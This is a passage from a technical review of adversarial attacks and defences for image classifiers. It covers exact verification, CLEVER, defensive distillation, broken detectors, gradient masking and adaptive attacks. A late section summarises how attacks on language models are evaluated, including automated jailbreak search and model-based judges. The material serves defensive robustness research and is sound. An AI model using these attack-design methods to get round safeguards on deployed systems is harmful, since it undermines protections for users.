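At a budget of 0.1, PGD missed adversarial examples for about 0.3% of the images, but at 0.4 it missed them for almost 10%. It was most likely to fail on images whose true minimum was close to the budget. An attack that finds changes 10% larger than the minimum can still succeed when the budget is twice the minimum, but not when the budget is only 5% above it.

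### A larger test with seven attacks

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) used MIPVerify to build UG100, a collection of exact and attack-generated adversarial examples for about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The study trained nine networks per data set, with between about 2,000 and 80,000 weights, and measured untargeted L∞ distances. For each image it kept the closest result from seven attacks: the Carlini and Wagner attack, DeepFool, PGD, iterative and one-step gradient sign, the Brendel and Bethge attack (which searches along the decision boundary) and uniform random noise. The table shows how far above the exact distance the results were on average.

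| Attacks used | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| All except Carlini and Wagner | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner alone | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Best single attack | 10.9% (iterative gradient sign) | 6.1% (DeepFool) |

The Carlini and Wagner attack was mediocre alone but useful in the pool. On each data set, only one other attack made a bigger difference when Marro and Lombardi removed it (Brendel and Bethge on MNIST, DeepFool on CIFAR-10). Removing random noise or the one-step method made no difference. This supports the suspicion that the newer combinations of attacks may lose something by leaving out the Carlini and Wagner attack. But it needed a long search to contribute this much. With settings that allowed far fewer steps, removing it raised the pool's error by less than 0.3 percentage points on either data set.

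A straight line relating the pool's distances to the exact distances explained 99.2% of the variation on MNIST and 99.7% on CIFAR-10. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack which always overstated the distance by 10% would be as informative as an exact one, because the error would be easy to correct. They fitted a correction meant to exceed the true distance on only 1% of images. On images not used for fitting, it exceeded the true distance 0.9% to 1.2% of the time, depending on the network. But fitting such a correction requires exact distances for the same network, so it can't be done for networks too large to verify.

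In their results, the pool's error was larger after PGD adversarial training than after ordinary training for all six network designs, which complicates comparisons between defended and undefended networks. The biggest increase was on one MNIST design, from 4.5% to 8.8%. A comparison based on the pool would overstate the benefit of adversarial training there by about 4%, which is small compared with a fourfold gain but could matter when two defences perform similarly.

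These averages leave out the 12% of MNIST examples and 16% of CIFAR-10 examples that MIPVerify did not solve exactly. The CIFAR-10 networks were also poor classifiers, with at most 56% accuracy, because Marro and Lombardi had to keep them small enough for the solver.

### Estimating a lower bound with CLEVER

For a network too large for exact verification, a lower bound on the smallest adversarial change would limit how far an attack's result could be above the minimum. One approach uses the steepest rate at which the logit margin can change near the image, called the local Lipschitz constant. In the two-pixel example, the margin is 1 and the gradient has length 5 everywhere. The margin can't fall by more than 5 per unit of L2 distance, so no adversarial example can be closer than 1/5 = 0.2. In a real network the gradient varies, so a valid bound needs its greatest length anywhere within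 the chosen radius.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed estimating that value by sampling. To compute their score, CLEVER, they measure the gradient at 1,024 random points near the image and record the largest. They do this 500 times, fit a statistical distribution with an upper limit to the 500 maxima, and take that limit as the steepest slope. The score is the margin divided by this slope. CLEVER requires no search for adversarial examples and can be computed for ImageNet networks. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still includes it among the methods for estimating Lipschitz constants.

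The CLEVER score was not always a true lower bound on the smallest adversarial change. On the ImageNet network Inception v3, it was higher than the distance at which the Carlini and Wagner attack had already found an adversarial example for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class. The average score was still below the attack's average L2 distance, at 0.466 against 0.595 for random target classes. On an MNIST network with a defence that caps each ReLU's output, even the average score was too high, at 3.31 against the attack's 2.35 for the least likely class.

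These errors arise when the random points miss a steep region, which can make the estimated slope too low and the score too high. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) demonstrates an extreme case, in which each pixel is rounded to one of 255 levels before it enters the network. The rounding barely changes the classifications, but it makes the network's output change only in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER then samples only zeros and rates a fragile network as extremely robust. Goodfellow's broader objection was that CLEVER estimates a bound without guaranteeing it, and gives no warning when it fails.

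In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER is for people who know how their network works and can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding step. On an ImageNet network with coarse rounding, this method gave an average score of 0.262 for random targets, compared with 0.356 without rounding, so the rounding no longer inflated the score. This answers the staircase example, but only for users who know what is masking the gradient. It does not explain the impossible scores on Inception v3, which had no such defence.

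### How large a network verifiers can handle

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues put the limit for exact verification at networks of a few hundred units. Tjeng and colleagues soon verified a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units at a fixed L∞ budget, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But that network had been trained to make proofs easier, and it classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly.

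The number of units in a network is a poor guide to how long verification takes. One of their MNIST networks had 48,064 units, but only about 312 of them could switch pieces within the budget, and verification took 46 seconds per image on average. Another had a tenth as many units, but about 546 could switch, and verification took 136 seconds.

α,β-CROWN won the annual neural network verification competition in both 2025 and 2026 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The tool computes approximate bounds quickly on a graphics processor and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. The 2026 benchmarks included a vision transformer and VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier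 with about 138 million weights.

A verifier that can complete a competition task on VGG-16 may not be able to find the network's closest adversarial example. The task usually fixes the permitted perturbation in advance, and a small one can be much easier to check. Finding the minimum requires proving that no adversarial example exists within a distance just below it, where loose bounds are least useful. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming, the method behind MIPVerify, only on smaller networks. Another tool in the 2025 competition had a method for larger networks that gave only probabilistic guarantees.

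Rounding errors also make the exact minimum uncertain. Many proofs assume perfect arithmetic, but computers round every result. The closest adversarial example lies where two logits are almost equal, so rounding can change which one is larger. Earlier competition rules allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove that no counterexample existed while another received credit for finding one. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues stopped counting a counterexample as a refutation of another tool's proof if it worked only within the tolerance.

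Nobody therefore knows whether the errors of 2% to 12% found on small networks also apply to large ones. A larger network may have more local minima where an attack can get stuck, or so many nearby adversarial examples that an attack finds a close one more easily. The exact comparisons also used only L∞ and L1, so they did not test the L2 attack, the strongest and most widely used of Carlini and Wagner's three.

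## Case studies: defences tested with the attacks

Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it, because most of the networks they want to protect are too large for exact verifiers. For most of the best-known defences, earlier attacks had failed because the search for an adversarial example broke down, even though the decision boundary was still close to the input.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that such tests are worth running even where nobody expects an attacker, because robustness measures a kind of progress that accuracy does not. A classifier that beats people on ordinary images can do no better than random guessing on perturbed ones.

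### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to copy a large network into a smaller one. The large network labels the training images with its own probabilities, called soft labels, and the small network learns from those. Instead of the ordinary label "7", a badly written 7 might get a soft label that gives a probability of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) kept both networks the same size and used distillation to make the second one more robust.

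Their method divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T)

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Logits of 2, 1 and 0.1 give probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 at T = 1, but 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at T = 10. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as T = 100.
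2. Use the teacher, still at that temperature, to compute a soft label for every training image.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to prevent overconfidence and the high temperature to make the network less sensitive to its input. The derivative of each probability with respect to each pixel contains the factor 1/T, so raising T shrinks the derivative if the logits stay the same. They thought the network would remain less sensitive after T was set back to 1 because the weights don't change, but said this needed further analysis.

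They tested the defence with JSMA, the attack that alters a few pixels at a time. For each data set they took 100 images and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong classes. An attempt failed if it needed to alter more than 112 input values. The table gives the attack's success rates.

| Temperature in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
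| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The well-known fall in attack success rate from 95% to 0.5% comes from the MNIST column. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

Papernot and colleagues also found that distillation had almost eliminated the gradients. After distillation at T = 100, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 before. They attributed the robustness to this reduction. But they were using 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so the attack may have had no usable gradient to follow.

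### Why the earlier attacks failed

Carlini and Wagner found that distillation makes a network's logits larger. During training, the softmax divides the logits by the temperature T, so the network learns logits about T times larger to produce confident probabilities. The average L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Setting the temperature back to 1 after training removes the division but leaves the large logits.

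Suppose the logits of 2, 1 and 0.1 become 200, 100 and 10. The predicted class stays the same, and if every logit grows by the same factor for every image, the decision boundary doesn't move. But the second class now has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the third has one so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. Gradients computed from these probabilities usually round to zero as well.

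L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA in the original test all depended on those gradients. L-BFGS worked again when Carlini and Wagner gave it their logit loss. They point out that dividing the logits by T before the softmax would also make it work, although this doesn't change any of the network's predicted classes.

Two other failures are harder to explain. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why. The version of JSMA that uses logits also failed, although it avoids the rounding problem. They argued that JSMA gives every class equal weight, so it rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the pixel also raises the logit of a very unlikely class by 15. Larger logits, they said, make this weakness worse. But multiplying all the logits by 100 would not change which pixels JSMA chooses, so distillation must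 also have changed the logits relative to one another.

### What the stronger attacks found

Carlini and Wagner distilled their own MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at T = 100. Their three attacks succeeded every time. These are the average distances for random target classes:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
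| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This fits the MNIST results, where no distance rose by more than 25%. On CIFAR-10, the L2 and L∞ distances both rose by about 80%. The attack did need larger changes there, although an L2 distance of 0.60 is still a typical change of less than three brightness levels out of 255. Part of the increase may also come from the attack searching less well on distilled networks, since the distances it finds are only upper bounds on the smallest change that would work.

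A second experiment tested more clearly whether raising the temperature moves the decision boundary or only hinders an attack's search. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked them with both JSMA and their L2 attack. As in the original study, JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose. The average L2 distance was essentially uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). On MNIST, raising the temperature therefore made JSMA fail more often but barely moved the boundary.

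In their last test, Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples for an ordinary network and checked whether these also fooled the distilled network, without using the distilled network's gradients. The confidence parameter κ controlled how strongly the ordinary network misclassified each example. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, the transfer rate rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

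The higher κ suggests that the distilled network was somewhat harder to fool, or that it differed more from the network used to make the examples. But its vanishing gradients could not protect it, because the attack used only gradients from the undefended network. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Papernot and colleagues later extended defensive distillation to deal with the numerical problems.

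Carlini and Wagner recommended testing any new defence with a strong direct attack and checking that high-confidence adversarial examples from an ordinary network don't transfer to it. A high transfer rate is good evidence against a defence, but a low one is only weak evidence for it, because even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

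### Looking for a signature of adversarial examples

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Every detector depends on a theory about how adversarial examples differ from ordinary images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, and so also tested the theories behind them.

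Carlini and Wagner first used their ordinary L2 attack, which ignores detectors. Six of the ten detectors did much worse against it than their designers had believed. They then designed an attack for each detector with full knowledge of how it worked. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data sets. Where relevant, they also tested an attacker who knew the detector's type but not its weights, and the attack usually succeeded through transfer.

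The table shows how much some of the detectors increased the average L2 distance when the attack took them into account.

| What the detector does | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an extra class for adversarial examples | 10% | under 5% |
| Uses a separate network to examine the image | 13% | under 5% |
| Uses a separate network to examine the classifier's inner layers | – | 34% |
| Blurs the image before classification | none | none |
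| Compares the last hidden layer with training images | 86% | ineffective even against the ordinary attack |
| Switches units off at random and checks whether the answer varies | 80% | about fivefold |

Several supposed signatures of adversarial examples were specific to particular attacks. The detector that examined the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of examples from the L2 attack and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

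Another apparent signature of adversarial examples came from the MNIST data set itself. Principal component analysis describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the data. On MNIST, adversarial examples contained far more of the last patterns than ordinary digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border around MNIST digits. The last 74 patterns consist mostly of border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation, so almost any change to the border stands out. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border.

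A related defence let the classifier see only the first few patterns. Fooling a fully connected network that used 25 patterns took perturbations nearly three times as large as fooling one that used all 784. This seems to confirm that adversarial examples depend on the rarely used patterns. But the restricted network was still less robust than an ordinary convolutional network, and adding the same restriction to a convolutional network did not help.

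The detector that compared hidden layers was designed on the assumption that an adversarial example would land in a sparse region, far from the training images of its new class. But in 80% of cases on CIFAR-10, the adversarial example closest to the original image lay nearer to the training images of the wrong class than the original did to those of its own class. By the last hidden layer, the network represents such an image as a fairly typical member of the wrong class.

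The detector that randomly switches off units worked best. It caught 75% of the L2 attack's examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. An attack designed for it succeeded 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 the perturbations had to be about five times larger, though they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner explain that an example has to fool many random variants of the network at once, which is about as hard as making one that transfers. They considered this the only detector they had not completely broken. Their first tailored attack made the detector look much stronger than it was, because the attack's loss was badly scaled and the detector still caught 60% of the examples.

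Three years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined a detector that adds noise to an image and checks how the logits shift. The detector's designers reported a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's attack usually stops just past the boundary, where a little noise can change the answer back, while PGD pushes much further and leaves the network unusually confident. The detector was picking up these two traits. An attack designed for it produced examples with neither trait. All of them fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none.

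### Gradient masking

Distillation made gradients useless without moving the boundary far, an effect called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for it in nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine had been presented as able to withstand attackers with full access, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

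The defences masked gradients in three ways:

- **Blocked or incorrect gradients.** Thermometer encoding replaces a pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row as it was, which makes the gradient zero.
- **Random gradients.** A network that resizes each image at random gives a different gradient every time.
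- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** Some defences run a long loop to clean up the image before classifying it. The gradient has to pass back through every round of the loop and can shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

Athalye and colleagues restored a usable gradient in each case. When computing the gradient, and only then, they replaced any step that blocked it with a smooth approximation. They averaged random gradients over many draws. They then attacked with PGD for L∞ and with Carlini and Wagner's method for L2. The table compares the accuracy under attack that the designers reported with the accuracy under the new attacks.

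| Defence | Data set | Reported | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches, and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

PixelDefend's designers argued that adversarial examples lie outside the region of likely images, so moving an image to a more likely version of itself should remove the perturbation. A similar defence, Defense-GAN, replaces each MNIST digit with the closest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. Defense-GAN would leave these unchanged if it always found the closest image, but its search is approximate and alters some of them,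 which is why the attack succeeded only 45% of the time. Although the generator is only a model of what digits look like, the result counts against the view that adversarial examples must be unlikely images.

One later defence masked gradients on purpose. Its layers, called k-winners-take-all, keep only their k largest outputs and set the rest to zero, so the logits jump when the image changes by as little as 0.1%. The designers reasoned that an attack can't follow a gradient that is valid only over a tiny distance. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, which smooths out the jumps. The designers had reported accuracy under attack of 13.1% for an ordinary network with these layers and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Attacking with the averaged gradient reduced these to 0% and 0.16%.

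### Adversarial training held up

The two defences that did not mask gradients both trained networks on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031, about 8 brightness levels out of 255, and Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims made for it. The claims made for a variant trained on examples generated for another network also held, but they were much weaker. At half that budget, the variant kept about 15% accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' network kept over 70%.

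Adversarial training worked less well when combined with gradient masking. Adding thermometer encoding lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack to 30%, and adding k-winners-take-all layers lowered it almost to zero. Masked gradients also hinder the attack that generates the training examples, so the network learns to resist only the weak examples that this attack finds.

Exact proofs, as well as attacks, support adversarial training. On a small MNIST network, the proofs showed that it had moved the boundary about four times further away. Its benefits are limited, however, as the network with 47% accuracy under attack still misclassified more than half of the test images.

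### Signs that an attack is failing

Basic logic can expose many failed attacks. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur when an attack is working properly:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
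- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The original paper on thermometer encoding contained one of these signs. The adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy against a direct attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another network.

By 2020, nearly all new defences were tested against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, up from close to zero in 2017 and about a third in 2018. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* nevertheless reports stronger attacks that substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences it examined. These attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Some designers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it for their own. Others had chosen a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded,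 so even a perfect search could end on an image that the network still classified correctly.

An attack's success can be misleading too. One of the thirteen defences combined several networks with random sampling, and a few thousand random perturbations per image were enough to push its accuracy on MNIST below 50%. This happened because its scores were noisy. When the researchers submitted an unaltered digit repeatedly, the classifier got it wrong 5% to 10% of the time. An attack that made thousands of attempts could therefore succeed by chance, regardless of where the decision boundary was.

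Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such warning signs into six automatic checks.

| What the program finds | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | The defence blocks gradients or makes them numerically unstable |
| Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | The gradients are too noisy to follow |
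| The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a different image | The attack program has a bug |
| The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | The attack needs more steps or a different step size |
| The example fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | The attack ignores part of the defence |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | The search is stuck and needs a different loss |

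The bug was that the PGD implementations in four popular code libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image of the search even when an earlier one had fooled the network.

Pintor and colleagues tried the checks on seven defences whose original tests were known to be wrong or open to doubt. At least one check gave a warning for each defence. After they repaired the attacks, accuracies that had ranged from 32% to 95% fell to 9% or less. Accuracy with defensive distillation fell from 95% to 1%. The original 95% could not have been right, because the L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every pixel of every digit the same mid-grey, and a classifier given identical images can be right about only one class in ten.

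The experiments also show the risk of relying on one standard attack. APGD with the cross-entropy loss left the distilled network with 99% accuracy, while APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio reduced its accuracy to zero. Against a defence that detects adversarial examples, cross-entropy was more effective, reducing accuracy to 3%, compared with 68% for the ratio.

No check gave a warning for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which kept 48% accuracy. For each of six more recent robust networks, most from the RobustBench ranking, an attack with no size limit failed on at least two of the ten images tested, so Pintor and colleagues called the reported accuracies unreliable. But a search that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well close to it, so these failures don't show how much accuracy a better attack would remove at the usual size limit.

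Passing all six checks would not prove a network robust either, because even a working attack gives only an upper bound on its robustness. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none.

### Rules for testing a defence

Carlini and Wagner and Athalye and colleagues drew practical rules from these failures:

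- State the claim precisely, with the data set, the distance, the budget and what the attacker knows.
- Use a strong iterative attack and give it enough steps. A defence that merely makes each attack take ten times longer has not become more robust.
- Finish the defence first, then design an attack against that exact version. Any later change to the defence calls for a new attack.
- Run several attacks and combine their results image by image, as AutoAttack does.
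- For a detector, report how many adversarial examples it catches and how many ordinary images it wrongly rejects. A detector with 60% accuracy could be useful if it never raises a false alarm, and useless if it rejects most ordinary images.
- Test on more than MNIST. The best detector on MNIST was useless on CIFAR-10.
- Publish the code. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them.

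Designing a new attack for each defence is the hardest requirement to standardise. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Tests of image classifiers now often use fixed collections of attacks, limits on computation and robustness curves that cover many perturbation budgets. Cinà and colleagues point out that the quality of these tests has begun to matter for regulation, because the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. Language models can also automate part of the work. The strongest agent tested in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) broke 21% of real defences, and models have improved considerably since.

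Evaluation has become harder with language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field is repeating its old mistakes on problems that are less clearly defined. For an image classifier, everyone can agree on what counts as a successful attack, such as a wrong label after a change of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel. For a language model, the aim is usually to prevent harmful answers, but "harmful" has no formal definition. The input has no natural limit either, because the model should not give a harmful answer whatever the prompt.

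The search is also harder for language models. An attack on an image can change a pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but an attack on text has to replace a word or part of a word, so gradients are a much poorer guide. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found worse failures in language models than automated attacks did, whereas automated attacks on image classifiers had long outperformed people. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

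Some tests of language models also let the attacker retrain the model, to find out whether it still contains dangerous knowledge. This would be pointless for an image classifier, because the attacker could train it to give wrong answers. Testers who allow retraining have to check that the gradient with respect to the weights is usable, and there are often a thousand times more weights than input values.

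Even after a successful search, researchers have to decide whether the answer was harmful, and they often use another language model to do this. Many of these automatic judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attack, even if it is harmless. If the defence uses a filter similar to the judge, both may miss the same harmful answers, and the defence gets a nearly perfect score. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test on the same system.

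Rando and colleagues treat image classification as an unsolved problem. After a decade of work, robustness to small perturbations is still largely out of reach, although it is the simplest version of the problem. It is simple partly because it limits how far an image can be changed, and that limit only approximates "looks the same to a person". To be robust to every change that looks the same to a person, a classifier must resist all changes within the limit, but doing so isn't sufficient.

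## Measuring distance to the boundary across a data set

Running the attack on thousands of images estimates an input margin for each one. Researchers use the distribution of these margins to study what a network has learned. They can see which images lie unusually close to the boundary, whether those images belong to particular groups, and which kinds of change move an image across the boundary in the shortest distance.

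Running the full Carlini and Wagner attack on a whole data set takes a lot of computation. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) used it to rank images in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, and Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) used it alongside DeepFool to compare groups in *Fairness Through Robustness*. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) used only DeepFool, arguing that the Carlini and Wagner attack is slower and harder to tune, and that it generally finds very similar perturbations. The evidence that the two attacks give similar results is mixed. DeepFool did worse in Carlini and Wagner's own L2 tests but better in L∞ on small CIFAR-10 networks for which the exact distances were known.

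Other substitutes take even less computation. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) estimates the accuracy of robust networks under attack from their logit margins. The method attacks a small sample of images to find the logit margin that best corresponds to the chosen perturbation budget, then uses only the logits of the remaining images. It was inaccurate for two networks in which the logit margin was a poor guide to the input margin. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026), the fast gradient sign method was much less effective at locating the boundary far from the training data, because the gradients there were vanishingly small.

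### Typical and unusual examples

If a network has seen many images like a given one, that image should lie far from the boundary. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot tested this idea on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ranked the images in five ways:

- by L2 distance to the closest adversarial example, or by a faster but less accurate L∞ distance;
- by how little the network's output for the image changes after further training on other data;
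- by how closely an ensemble of networks agrees on the image;
- by the ensemble's average confidence;
- by how strong a privacy guarantee a network can have in training and still classify the image correctly. Such training adds noise that hides the influence of rare examples.

The five rankings were strongly correlated, but this is weaker support than five independent measurements would give, because agreement and confidence both come from ensembles of networks. On the three smaller data sets, adversarial distance correlated very strongly with stability under further training. Carlini and colleagues suggest that both depend on the distance to the boundary, because an attack moves the image and further training moves the boundary.

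They also asked 400 people to judge more than 100,000 images. Each person saw nine images of one class at a time and picked either the best or the worst example. For MNIST, 25% of the images chosen as worst came from the tenth with the smallest adversarial distances, compared with the 10% expected by chance. When 50 people saw identical grids, agreement was 80% on the worst image but only 27% on the best.

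The rankings are most informative where they disagree. Networks classify the digit 1 with very high confidence, yet images of it have small adversarial distances, so confidence alone would overstate their robustness. In Fashion-MNIST, some "shirts" look like dresses or shorts. The ensemble was confident about them, but they lay close to the boundary and were learned only when privacy protection was weak. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the networks had memorised these images as exceptions. Images that did well on the other rankings but badly on the privacy ranking were rare but legitimate variants, including all the 1s with serifs in the MNIST training set.

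Training on different parts of the ranking showed that unusual images, those closest to the boundary, can be useful training data. With only 5,000 training images, the most unusual ones worked best on MNIST, giving nearly 99% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best 5,000 started at the 60th percentile of distance and gave 77%. Many of the CIFAR-10 images closest to the boundary were ambiguous or mislabeled. But with more than about 20,000 training images, choosing the unusual ones gave higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 too. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on 5,000 typical images were about twice as robust as those trained on 5,000 unusual ones.

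### Groups that lie closer to the boundary

Two groups can have the same accuracy but different margins, a difference that Nanda and colleagues call robustness bias. For each group, they plot the fraction of images that are correctly classified and lie more than τ from the boundary, against τ. They then compare the area under this curve with the area for the rest of the data set. If the areas are 0.3 for the group and 0.4 for the rest, the group's score is (0.3 − 0.4)/0.4, or −0.25. A negative score means that the group is less robust.

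Nanda and colleagues trained five common convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two sets of face photographs, UTKFace and Adience. On UTKFace, where the networks predicted a person's age group, images labelled as black and images of people aged 40 to 60 had smaller margins in all the networks. Images labelled as Asian and images of children under 15 had larger margins. The order of the other groups varied between networks. They infer that robustness bias depends on both the data and the network, and they also call predicting age from faces a flawed task.

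Some of the bias seems to come from pretraining. After one pass through the training data, more than 80% of the scores already had the same sign as at the end of training. Networks pretrained on ImageNet showed differences at that stage, whereas a network trained only on UTKFace showed almost none.

Nanda and colleagues tested how reliably the attacks find such differences by using logistic regression, a linear model for which they could calculate every distance exactly. Both attacks gave the difference the right sign for 125 of 151 groups, or 83%. Most of those groups were classes of object in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the figure is only weak evidence about race or gender. The errors are puzzling because DeepFool should be almost exact on a linear model. If the attacks ran on the same model as the exact calculation, the errors probably came from something other than a failed search. Perhaps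 the attacks kept pixels within their valid range and the exact calculation did not.

On the five convolutional networks, the two attacks agreed about the sign in 708 of 755 comparisons, or 94%. Both attacks can miss the same nearby boundary, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. Nanda and colleagues also used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of an image and gives a lower bound on the distance that probably holds. Its signs matched those from the Carlini and Wagner attack in 73% of the UTKFace comparisons but only 54% of those on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give about 50%. But the bound applies to the smoothed network, so disagreement doesn't prove that the attack was wrong.

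An attack's error can make two groups with the same true margins appear to differ. Suppose both groups have an average margin of 0.040, and the attack overstates one by 5% and the other by 15%. The measured averages are 0.042 and 0.046, so one group appears about 10% more robust. Comparisons with exact proofs on small networks have shown errors large enough for this to happen, but nobody has measured whether the errors differ between groups of people.

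The score can also mislead because the printed formula divides by all the images in a group, including those the network misclassifies. If two groups have an average margin of 0.4 among correctly classified images, but the network's accuracy is 80% for one and 60% for the other, the areas are 0.32 and 0.24. The second group then scores −0.25 because of its lower accuracy. Accuracy on UTKFace was only about 70%, so this effect could be substantial. Dividing by only the correctly classified images would remove it.

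Comparisons between data sets need even more care because pixel values may be scaled differently. Nanda and colleagues divided Adience's pixel values by about 0.226 before training and left the scale of UTKFace unchanged. The median exact distance for logistic regression was 0.38 on Adience and 0.12 on UTKFace. If they measured distances after scaling, the Adience figure corresponds to about 0.086 on the original scale, and logistic regression would be less robust on Adience than on UTKFace.

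Resolution also affects L2 distance. Suppose that every pixel in an image becomes a block of four identical pixels, and the network begins by averaging each block. The picture and the network's answer stay the same, but the smallest L2 perturbation doubles in length because four pixels must change by the same amount that one did before. The L∞ distance doesn't change. Two groups photographed at different resolutions could therefore differ in L2 distance but not in L∞ distance.

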